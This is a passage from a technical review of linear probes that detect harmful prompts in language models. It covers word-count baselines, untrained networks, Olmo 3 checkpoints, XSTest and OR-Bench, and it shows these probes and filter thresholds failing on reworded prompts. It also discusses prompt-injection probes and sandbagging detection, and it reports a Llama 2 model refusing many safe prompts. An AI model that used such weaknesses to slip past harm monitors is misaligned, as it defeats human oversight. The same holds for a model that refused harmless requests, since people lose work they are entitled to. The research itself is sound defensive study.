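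A more useful control keeps the suspected cue and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels.

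The same could be done for harm. Suppose a collection has 100 harmful prompts, of which 90 are commands and 10 are questions, and 100 harmless prompts with the proportions reversed. The experimenter shuffles the labels among the commands, and separately among the questions. A control probe can then be right 90% of the time by calling every command harmful and every question harmless. Measured against this control, a harm probe with 99% accuracy has a selectivity of 9 points, instead of the 49 it would have against a control with 50% accuracy. The weakness of this method is that the experimenter has to guess the cue in advance.

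### How an untrained network preserves the words

An untrained network has the architecture of the real model but random weights, so it can't have learned what harm is. If a probe still separates harmful from harmless prompts in the network's activations, the separation comes from differences in the text of the prompts.

A network with random weights still preserves information that a probe can use. Each token's starting vector is random, but "steal" gets the same one every time, and the residual stream carries it forward. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so a linear probe can tell the tokens apart.

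Attention carries the other words to the token that the probe reads. With random weights it has no reason to favour one token over another, so as a rough approximation it averages them. It then adds to the last position

(1/n)(Ve₁ + Ve₂ + … + Veₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the vectors of the n tokens and V is a random matrix. A probe with weights w turns this into

(1/n)(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ), with sᵢ = w·Veᵢ

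which is an average of one score per word. The linear probe has become a word-counting classifier.

With the difference in means, a word's score is roughly proportional to its share of the words in the harmful prompts minus its share in the harmless ones, because the word vectors are nearly perpendicular. "Steal" gets a positive score if it occurs mostly in harmful prompts. The question mark also gets a positive score if the harmful prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions. The real network also has normalisation steps and MLPs, which complicate the arithmetic but don't remove the information about which words a prompt contains.

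In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger result that, under mild assumptions, a randomly initialised transformer has probability zero of producing the same last-token vector for two different prompts. The difference between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights (a kind of smooth function), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights that has probability zero. The first case is impossible because some choice of weights always separates the prompts. The proof also covers models after training, and billions of comparisons in six real models found no two prompts with the same vector.

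An untrained network therefore fully satisfies Harding's information criterion. If no prompt has both labels, the vector almost surely determines the label, so H(Z | h) = 0 even with random weights. This information may still be hard to extract with a linear probe, but when word frequencies differ between the classes, the averaging described above makes much of it easy to extract.

Other experiments suggest that random networks preserve mostly the identity of individual words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simple features. In random networks, these features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. *The Signs Were Always There*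 (2026) searched for readable features in untrained copies of three models and got scores of 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. It attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between input word vectors that survive random projection.

### Beating chance and beating a random network

Probes can score well even on untrained networks. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags when an untrained network processed ELMo's trained word vectors. That was only 0.3 percentage points below the score for ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was much lower for the untrained network, at 20.6, and Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity there.

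*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper trains the same probe on B copies of the network, each with new random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

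With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One experiment used probes on BERT, another early transformer, to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies, although the gap grew in later layers. For part-of-speech tags, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable from those on the random copies. Sentiment resembles harm in that individual words, such as "awful" and "wonderful" for sentiment, indicate much of the answer.

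A trained model that fails this test may still have the concept, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence for it. Another measure may also show a difference that accuracy doesn't. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises labels that are hard to learn. It found that this number differs greatly between trained and random networks.

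### Harm directions in Olmo 3

Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026), in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, applied both baselines to probes for harmfulness. They used Olmo 3 7B, an open model with checkpoints (saved copies) from throughout its training. They studied 39 checkpoints: 28 from the main stage of pretraining, from the untrained network to step 900,000; seven from two later stages; the finished base model; and three instruction-tuned versions.

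The harmful prompts came from seven categories of BeaverTails, including violence, privacy violation and financial crime, with 1,000 training prompts and about 150 test prompts per category. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca. For each checkpoint and category, Pace and colleagues computed the difference in means at layer 15, which they chose because it gave the highest AUROC in the final instruction-tuned model.

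An earlier draft of *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reported an AUROC of about 0.9 or more near initialisation. The AUROC stayed near its maximum for most of training, and the curves for the seven categories were almost identical. A barely trained network thus gave nearly the same result as one trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

Pace and colleagues randomly swapped labels in the training set 20 times, recomputed the direction each time and tested it on the correctly labelled test prompts. The mean AUROC was 0.512, close to chance. The harm direction looks excellent against this baseline, even though the comparison with an untrained network makes it look nearly worthless as evidence of learning. The two results are compatible, because a classifier that only counts words would also do well with the real labels and fail with random ones.

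Individual runs with random labels varied widely at later checkpoints, and some had very high or very low AUROCs. Suppose a fraction p of the prompts randomly labelled harmful really are harmful, and a fraction q of those labelled harmless. The difference in means is then approximately

(p − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) + noise

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the true averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Even if p is 0.51 and q is 0.49, the first term can dominate the scores when the two classes are far apart compared with the spread within each. The "random" direction then points partly along the real one, or partly against it. This spread arises because the test prompts kept their real labels. It means that a single run with random labels can mislead, and also that a direction needs only a slight overlap with the class difference to separate the prompts well.

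### Changing the words and the sentence form

Pace and colleagues tested what the untrained network's score depended on by having a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary with the same meaning. They kept the directions from the original training prompts. Early AUROCs fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 in some categories, so shared vocabulary accounted for much of the score. But for violence and privacy, the AUROC stayed near its ceiling even at initialisation.

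An untrained network can't recognise a paraphrase, so some surface cue must have survived the rewriting. That cue was plausibly punctuation. The instructions for rewriting the harmful prompts specified the same average length and distribution of punctuation as the training set. BeaverTails consists largely of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so question marks could still have separated the classes after nearly all the words had changed.

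They also tested the directions on prompt sets from *False Sense of Security* (2025), in which harmless versions of harmful prompts keep the original sentence structure. On these sets, the untrained network scored near chance, and the AUROC generally rose with training. The earlier draft gives a range of about 0.5 to 0.7 at initialisation, the upper end of which is somewhat above chance. When the harmless versions also differed in structure, scores were again high early in training.

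The harmful and harmless versions of the structure-matched prompts still contain different words. If the direction from the untrained network had mainly picked up alarming vocabulary common to all harmful prompts, it should have separated the two versions fairly well. It did not, which suggests that sentence form and the particular vocabulary of BeaverTails mattered more than alarming words in general.

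The probe's higher score on the trained model than on the untrained one is better evidence that the model learned something relevant. But the model need not have learned to judge harm. Training also gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, so a direction fitted on "steal" will respond to "pilfer" in a trained model but not in a random one. A probe that generalised from some alarming words to their synonyms would show much the same improvement.

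Probes don't always score highly at initialisation, either. Pace and colleagues repeated the experiment with true and false statements about cities, and the AUROC started lower and rose during pretraining. They think the dataset is probably the reason, since it may contain fewer shortcuts. This fits the word-counting account, because true and false statements about where a city is can use the same words.

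The untrained network also complicates claims about how models organise kinds of harm. In Olmo 3, the directions for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drugs were close together, and privacy was an outlier. Part of this pattern was already present at step 0, where it could only have come from similarities in the prompts, so not all of it reflects what the model learned about harm. The pattern changed most between step 0 and step 100,000, and much less afterwards.

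### Steering with directions from different stages of training

Directions from the untrained network and the trained one both separate the prompts, so Pace and colleagues also tested how the directions affect a model's responses. They steered the final instruction-tuned model with directions from six checkpoints, multiplying each direction by a factor α between −2 and 2. The test questions were a mixture of harmful and harmless ones, and the unmodified model refused about 31% of them. Another language model classified each response as a refusal, an answer or incoherent text.

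Directions from the earliest checkpoints tended to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers suspected that these vectors were too long, but rescaling them didn't make them control refusal reliably. From around 100,000 steps onward, small values of α produced predictable changes. Adding a direction increased refusals, sometimes until the model refused nearly every question, while subtracting it reduced them only modestly. Directions from the checkpoints with instruction training had the strongest effect, and even small positive values of α could raise refusals sharply.

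Directions from early checkpoints may have failed to steer because Pace and colleagues added every direction to the final model, whose activations are organised differently from those of an untrained network. Yet the direction from step 0 separated prompts at later checkpoints with a high AUROC, despite being of little use for steering.

A likely reason is that a direction can order prompts correctly even if only a small part of it lies along the class difference, provided the prompts vary little along the rest. But adding the direction shifts the activations along all of it, including the large part that has nothing to do with harm.

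The later directions are more informative. A checkpoint at 100,000 steps has not been trained to refuse anything, so its harm direction can't simply represent a refusal the model was about to give. The direction still raises refusals in the final model, which suggests that refusal training made use of something learned in pretraining. That could be a concept of harm or a feature for alarming language, since an instruction-tuned model that refuses dangerous-sounding prompts would refuse more often if every prompt sounded dangerous.

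## Probes that fail when the wording is controlled

Pace and colleagues took their structure-matched prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which Cheng Wang, Zeming Wei and colleagues released in September 2025 and published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Wang and colleagues made the prompts to test whether probes detect harm. They concluded that probes mostly learn surface cues, namely trigger words and instructional patterns (how a request is phrased).

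They studied seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they probed the last token's activation at the last layer with a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

### From one collection of prompts to another

When the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless, accuracy was always above 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained probes to separate Alpaca from either BeaverTailsEval (test questions from the BeaverTails project) or ForbiddenQuestions (questions asking for help with prohibited activities). They tested these probes on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions and questions. The table shows three of the fourteen results.

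| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each new dataset contains only one class, so the last three columns give the share of its prompts that the probe labelled correctly. No probe labelled more than 31% of the HarmBench prompts or 44% of the AdvBench prompts as harmful. Probes on the larger Llama and Gemma models missed more harmful prompts than probes on the smaller ones.

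Sentence form could explain much of this. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that classified questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the training datasets but label nearly every AdvBench prompt harmless. Sentence form would also explain why Llorente-Saguer's harm directions transferred so much better, since the harmful prompts in that study were commands in both training and testing.

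Training on many datasets makes this kind of accident less likely. *When Benchmarks Lie* proposes a stricter test for probes, using 18 datasets of harmful requests and attacks on AI systems. The experimenter trains a probe on all but one of the datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

### Counting words

Wang and colleagues compared their probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which are text-only baselines. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each word occurs in each class of training prompts and scores a new prompt by

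log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + sum over its words of log [P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless)]

If "steal" is ten times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, each "steal" adds 2.3 to the score, and each "poem" subtracts 1.6 if that word is five times as common in harmless prompts. The classifier ignores word order, though Wang and colleagues also tried versions that count two-word and three-word sequences.

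These classifiers, which used single words and word pairs, correctly labeled 84% to 100% of held-out prompts from the training datasets, and more than 95% for most combinations of datasets. The probes did only slightly better, so a probe's accuracy on such datasets is weak evidence that its model contributes anything beyond the words.

The comparison doesn't show that the probes use the words, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy with different information. The evidence would be much stronger if naive Bayes classifiers trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca had also missed most of AdvBench, and had missed the same prompts as the probes. But Wang and colleagues report the word-count results only for the datasets used in training.

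### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

To separate phrasing from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes to distinguish the original harmful prompts from harmless ones in Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the cleaned versions. A probe that detects harm should classify these as harmless.

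The probes wrongly labeled most of the cleaned prompts harmful. Accuracy on these prompts ranged from 8% to 37% across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones. It was lowest for JailbreakBench prompts in Gemma-3-4B, with Alpaca as the harmless class.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless content. Most of the false alarms disappeared, and accuracy on the AdvBench versions rose from 24.4% to 82.7% in Gemma-3-4B, from 20.6% to 96.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 26.4% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5-14B. The next table gives the share of AdvBench prompts that the Llama probe flagged as harmful.

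| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99.5% | not reported |
| Harmless | 79.4% | 4.0% |

Replacing the harmful content lowered the share by 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing lowered it by another 75. Phrasing clearly had a large influence on this probe's decisions. The experiment did not include paraphrased harmful prompts, which would have shown whether the probe responded to harm at all without the original phrasing.

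The probes' worse performance on the cleaned prompts is a failure, as is clear from the paper's discussion of the paraphrases, where high accuracy means that the probe correctly classified the prompts as harmless. Another sentence in the paper could be misread, because it says that a classifier that understands harm would do *worse* on the cleaned prompts, which would make the result a success for the probes.

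The automatic rewriting also introduced problems. GPT-4o was instructed to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sound or look like them, and the instructions included "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A model may process such a sentence as a misspelling of the original. GPT-4o was also instructed to preserve the original meaning, which conflicts with removing the harm. If any prompts remained harmful after the rewriting, the probe's correctly flagging them counted as an error. The paraphrasing may then have repaired the odd sentences, so some of the recovery could come from more natural English rather than from the loss of an instructional pattern.

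### Safe prompts with alarming words

To test the effect of trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the safe prompts from XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. Their probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

Other researchers got almost no false alarms on the same prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) computed harm directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench prompts. These probes flagged 0% to 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) scored prompts by the angle of their activations and perfectly separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe prompts in all six models (AUROC 1.000).

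If probes generally responded to alarming words, they would have produced false alarms in these studies as well. The difference more likely comes from the training data. XSTest's safe prompts are mostly questions, so a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands could flag them because they are questions, whatever words they contain. Schwarz's probes were trained on harmful commands, so they would have had no such reason to flag a question. Wang and colleagues don't name the training datasets for their XSTest result, which makes this explanation hard to check. They could have tested it by running the same probes on ordinary questions without alarming words.

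### Changing the layer, the classifier and the model

The probes also failed at layers before the last. Wang and colleagues trained probes at three depths on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca and tested them on AdvBench. The ranges below cover Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

| Layer | Accuracy on the training datasets | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.2% to 97.9% | 23.3% to 32.5% |
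| Middle | 99.6% to 99.9% | 31.7% to 46.0% |
| Last | 99.5% to 99.6% | 34.2% to 43.4% |

Such high accuracy at the first layer again suggests that the probes detect wording. A final question mark might account for most of the accuracy, since Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. However, probes on the middle layers recognised 8 to 14 percentage points more AdvBench prompts than those on the first layer, which is modest evidence that further processing adds information that transfers to new data.

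Safety training made little difference either. The table compares probes on base and instruction-tuned models. The probes were again trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca, then tested on a new dataset, AdvBench.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

The paper's text describes the instruction-tuned models as marginally better on new data, but this is true only of Gemma. All six models scored above 99% on the training datasets. As in Llorente-Saguer's study, the base models' high scores count against the interpretation that the probes detect refusal.

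Wang and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a small neural network in place of the support vector machine, using Gemma-3-4B. All three classifiers scored 99.0% on the original prompts but only about 23% to 30% on the cleaned ones. Because all three learned from the same prompts, this doesn't confirm Wang and colleagues' conclusion that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm".

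### Why the probe had no reason to prefer harm

Phrasing and harm were correlated in the training sets. A probe learns whatever separates the two classes most easily, which may not be harm, even though the experimenter named the label "harmful".

Suppose a model does represent harm, and does so perfectly. The first number in its activations is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second number records phrasing and is 3 for the style of the harmful training set and 0 for the style of Alpaca. Harmful training prompts are then at (1, 3) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The widest gap between them lies along the line that joins them, so a support vector machine would use the score

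1 × harm + 3 × phrasing

with a threshold halfway between the classes, at 5.

| Prompt | Activations | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from the training dataset | (1, 3) | 10 | harmful |
| Harmless, from Alpaca | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Cleaned | (0, 3) | 9 | harmful |
| Cleaned and paraphrased | (0, 0) | 0 | harmless |
| Harmful, from a dataset phrased like Alpaca | (1, 0) | 1 | harmless |

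This probe classifies the training datasets perfectly, flags the cleaned prompts as harmful, regains accuracy on the paraphrases and misses harmful prompts from a new dataset. These results match the main findings of Wang and colleagues, even though the model here encodes harm without error. A different linear probe that read only the first number would label every row correctly.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. Cleaned prompts landed near the harmful originals, and the researchers infer that structure influences the activations more than meaning does. In the same example, the cleaned prompt at (0, 3) is also much closer to the harmful one at (1, 3) than to Alpaca at (0, 0). A plot of the largest variation would show mostly phrasing, and a smaller but perfectly reliable difference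 in harm could be invisible in it.

A model with no representation of harm could produce the same results. The experiments are good evidence of what these probes learned, but they reveal very little about which other directions existed in the activations. To find a direction for harm, an experimenter would have to train the probe on prompts where phrasing and harm vary independently.

### What accuracy at a fixed threshold leaves open

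These results are all accuracies at the threshold each probe learned in training, so they don't show whether harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. In the example, harmful prompts phrased like Alpaca's score 1, far below the threshold, but Alpaca's own prompts score 0, so the AUROC between the two groups is 1.

One can work out how much the reported accuracies reveal about the ordering. Let t be the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. If we pick one prompt from each class, the harmful prompt certainly scores higher when the probe flags it and not the harmless one, which happens in t(1 − f) of pairs. It certainly scores lower when the probe flags only the harmless prompt, in f(1 − t) of pairs. The accuracies don't reveal the order in the remaining pairs, so

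t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval classified 41.7% of AdvBench and 14% of Dolly as harmful. Those rates are consistent with an AUROC between the two datasets of anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92. The Llama-3.1-70B probe classified only 0.4% of AdvBench as harmful, yet its AUROC could be as high as 0.95. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC between the AdvBench originals and their cleaned versions could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.996.

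The uncertainty is also practical, because Tsatsos and Schwarz both measured thresholds that failed on new prompts even though the probe scores still ranked the prompts partly correctly. A wrong threshold matters to anyone who wants to block harmful requests, but it is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain than a failure to rank the prompts would be.

A probe can get better at ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones while catching fewer malicious prompts at a strict threshold. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines probes that read a prompt after the experimenter has added a short suffix. On a Llama model, a suffix with a content-free choice between A and B raised the mean AUROC from 0.898 to 0.934 across nine tests on held-out datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, these probes caught fewer malicious prompts than probes without the suffix.

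### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious, telling them to answer only "Yes" or "No". The models correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. When asked, Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts as malicious, while the two probes trained on its activations recognised 29.0% and 7.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harm but that the probes do not use this ability.

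The answers also show that a linear readout can work. To choose its next word, a language model compares the final vector h with a fixed vector for each word, after a rescaling step that leaves the order unchanged. It prefers "Yes" to "No" when

(u_yes − u_no)·h > 0

where u_yes and u_no are those fixed vectors, adjusted for the rescaling. This is a flat boundary in activation space. It separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly, and nobody had fitted it to any of these datasets.

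But h here comes from a longer input that includes the question. The model may compute whether a request is harmful only because the question is there. If so, the activations for the bare prompt need not contain the answer. *Prompted to Discriminate* offers some support for this, since the wording of the question evidently affects what a probe can read afterwards. On Llama, a suffix that named the criterion, malicious intent, gave about the same AUROC as the content-free suffix (0.936), but the probes detected about 28 percentage points more malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

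The direct test was also easy, because Wang and colleagues asked the models about ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, which word-count classifiers can usually separate too. A model that answered "Yes" to anything containing alarming words might have scored nearly as high. However, the models succeeded without training on these datasets, so they can't have picked up an accidental link such as the one between questions and harm. The models' answers on the cleaned prompts and on XSTest would have been much more informative, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

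So the probes fail on new datasets, but this doesn't clearly show that the models do. There is weaker evidence that the models recognise harm independently of alarming words.

### When removing words reverses the order

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent. Its subtitle describes these probes as "sophisticated keyword counters". They often score almost perfectly across datasets, but removing highly predictive words from the prompts lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models.

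An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score harmful prompts lower than harmless ones. If three harmful prompts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmless ones score 2.5, 4 and 5, the harmful prompt scores higher in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.11. Reversing the sign of every score raises it to 0.89. With 100 prompts in each class, chance alone would rarely move an AUROC more than 0.08 from 0.5, so the scores still help distinguish the two classes.

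A pure keyword counter wouldn't behave this way. If the probe's score depended only on the removed words, all prompts would tie after the removal, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Something else must have ranked the harmful prompts below the harmless ones. Suppose the trigger words in a harmful prompt add 5 to its score and the rest of the prompt subtracts 2, while harmless prompts score 0. Removing the trigger words would then lower the harmful prompts' scores from 3 to −2, moving them from above every harmless prompt to below.

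The probe may be responding to a side effect of the editing rather than to harm, because deleting words mainly from harmful prompts could leave them shorter or less grammatical than harmless ones. The paper's abstract does not describe how the words were removed, so the number alone can't distinguish these two explanations. Training a new probe on the edited prompts would show whether the classes are still separable, and comparing it with a text-only baseline would show whether separating them requires the model's activations.

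Removing textual clues has had milder effects on probes for other behaviours. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points. These probes relied partly on explicit text, but a perfect probe that lost 38 points would still score 0.62, above the chance level of 0.5.

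### Training on pairs

*The Illusion of Intent* also proposes a remedy, Contrastive Intent Probing, which trains probes on pairs of malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary. In a pilot, probes trained this way were substantially more robust on such pairs than probes trained the standard way.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a simple version of paired training. For each pair, the experimenter subtracts the benign vector x₀ from the malicious vector x₁ and adjusts the weights w to make

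log(1 + e^−(w·(x₁ − x₀)))

as small as possible on average. Anything the two prompts have in common cancels in the subtraction. In the earlier example, a harmful prompt at (1, 3) and its cleaned version at (0, 3) differ by (1, 0), so the probe can improve only by using the first number, which is harm. Phrasing no longer helps it.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests a similar remedy on probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. For each formatted attack in the training data, the researchers added a "clean twin" with the same material but no injection, along with a harmless request in the same format. With the same classifier, false alarms on clean twins fell from 59% to 17% in one test setting and from 39% to 6% in another. In the second setting, though, the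 probe also caught fewer plain-text attacks, down from 89% to 58%.

Matched pairs control only for the cues that both prompts share. The two prompts must differ somewhere, so a probe can still learn which words tend to appear in the harmful one. Schwarz trained classifiers on matched pairs in three models and reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. But word-count classifiers with the same training reached about 0.95 without access to a model's activations.

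## Prompts that share alarming words but differ in harm

Word-count classifiers separated Schwarz's matched pairs nearly as well as probes did, so the harmful prompts must still have shared some vocabulary. Vocabulary is much less useful in *XSTest*, for which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote safe questions containing alarming words, then edited them as little as possible to make them clearly unsafe. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

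Tsatsos trained probes on these prompts and compared them with classifiers that used only the text. The probes did much better than the classifiers on XSTest, but in three of the four models that lead partly or mostly disappeared on a second set of prompts.

### Contrast pairs

XSTest has 250 safe prompts, with 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word in a harmless sense ("execute a plan") or a figure of speech ("kill time"). Others have a harmless target, such as weeds, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The other six types cover definitions, historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination (two types), and private information about public or fictional figures (two types). There are only 200 unsafe prompts because the two discrimination types share one set of 25 unsafe counterparts, and so do the two privacy types.

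Every prompt is a single question, so a probe can't succeed by distinguishing questions from commands. The probes in *False Sense of Security* may have relied on that distinction before they failed on new datasets.

Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to find chat models that refuse too readily. An early version of Llama 2 refused 38% of the test's safe prompts outright and another 22% in part, including a question about where to buy a can of coke. The researchers attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. A probe that counts keywords would be oversensitive in the same way.

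### Holding out whole types of prompt

A random split into training and test prompts would have made the test too easy. Safe requests for definitions tend to begin with "What is", and some safe privacy questions name characters like James Bond. A probe could learn to associate these features with the safe label during training, then use them to classify the test prompts.

Tsatsos instead merged the 18 types (ten safe, eight unsafe) into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for every group. If "kill a person" were in the training set and "kill a Python process" in the test set, a classifier that only counts words would learn to associate "kill" with the unsafe label and then make a mistake because of the split. When both are in the test set, the word "kill" can't help or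 hurt the classifier's accuracy.

The table gives AUROCs for the four base models, and each probe's lead over the best text-only classifier. The OR-Bench columns show results from the second test.

| Base model | XSTest | Lead over text | OR-Bench | Lead over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
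| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

The best text-only classifier on XSTest used counts of three- to five-character sequences and had an AUROC of 0.728. Counting single words gave 0.679, adding word pairs gave 0.680, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. Wording therefore still helps a little in telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, since each edit that makes a prompt unsafe has to change some of its text, and a replacement like "person" may recur across several types of unsafe prompt.

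The probes beat the best text classifier in all eight groups for all four models. The size of the lead is less certain because there are only 450 prompts and the eight results are not independent. Any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow by an unknown amount. Tsatsos relies more on the agreement between models, although three of the four are Qwen models.

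### A second set of prompts

To test the probes on independent data, Tsatsos trained them on all of XSTest and applied them to OR-Bench. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model with few safety restrictions write toxic prompts and then rewrite each into five that should sound harmful but be safe. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe. Prompts that failed the vote went into a toxic set. A "hard" set was drawn from prompts that passed the vote but that at least three large models had refused. Tsatsos used 1,319 hard prompts as the safe class and 655 toxic prompts as the unsafe class.

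The probes' AUROCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. The same probes scored between 0.944 and 0.998 when everyday Alpaca instructions replaced the hard prompts as the safe class. The toxic prompts were the same in both comparisons, so how separable harmful and harmless prompts look depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. We should therefore be suspicious of near-perfect results from experiments that used Alpaca.

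At their default threshold, an estimated 50% probability of "unsafe", the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the hard prompts, and at most 3% of the Alpaca prompts. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm.

Some of these false alarms may come from debatable labels. The benchmark's published examples include "How can I create street art while avoiding legal consequences?" as a safe prompt and a question about gaining followers in ways that break community guidelines as a toxic one. When Cui and colleagues compared the voting models with human experts, the models passed 16% of the toxic prompts as safe. They estimate that, as a result, up to 1.8% of the full benchmark's 80,000 prompts, or about 1,400, are toxic. The hard set should have a higher share of these mistakes, because it was selected for prompts that models refuse, and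 models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts than safe ones. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the hard set might include "toxic or debatable prompts".

Mislabelling is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. If a fraction m of the hard prompts are really toxic and score like the other toxic prompts, then

measured AUROC = (1 − m) × true AUROC + m × 0.5

Llama-3.1-8B's measured AUROC of 0.669 could reflect a true AUROC of 0.9 only if 58% of the hard prompts were toxic (m = 0.58).

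### A threshold that stops working

A probe needs a score threshold to work as a filter. Tsatsos tried one that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At that threshold, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught only 19% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 22%, and the probe for Qwen2.5-32B caught 34%. Tsatsos explains that the probes score OR-Bench's toxic prompts lower than XSTest's unsafe prompts.

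The change of dataset may not be the only reason. The new threshold flags fewer toxic prompts than the default of zero, so it must be above zero. But the probes' AUROC on unseen XSTest prompts is about 0.9. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, with zero halfway between them, a threshold of zero would catch only about 82% of the unsafe prompts, and catching 90% would require a threshold below zero.

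The most likely explanation is that the threshold comes from the scores of the training prompts. With 450 prompts and thousands of dimensions, training can push those scores far from the boundary, and a threshold based on them would also be too strict for new XSTest-style prompts. The drop from 90% to between 19% and 34% is therefore a fair warning about deploying a probe with a threshold set this way, but it probably overstates how differently the probe responds to the two datasets.

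### What the lead over a text classifier measures

The model computes its activations h from the text alone, so they can't contain more information about the label Z than the text does:

I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; text)

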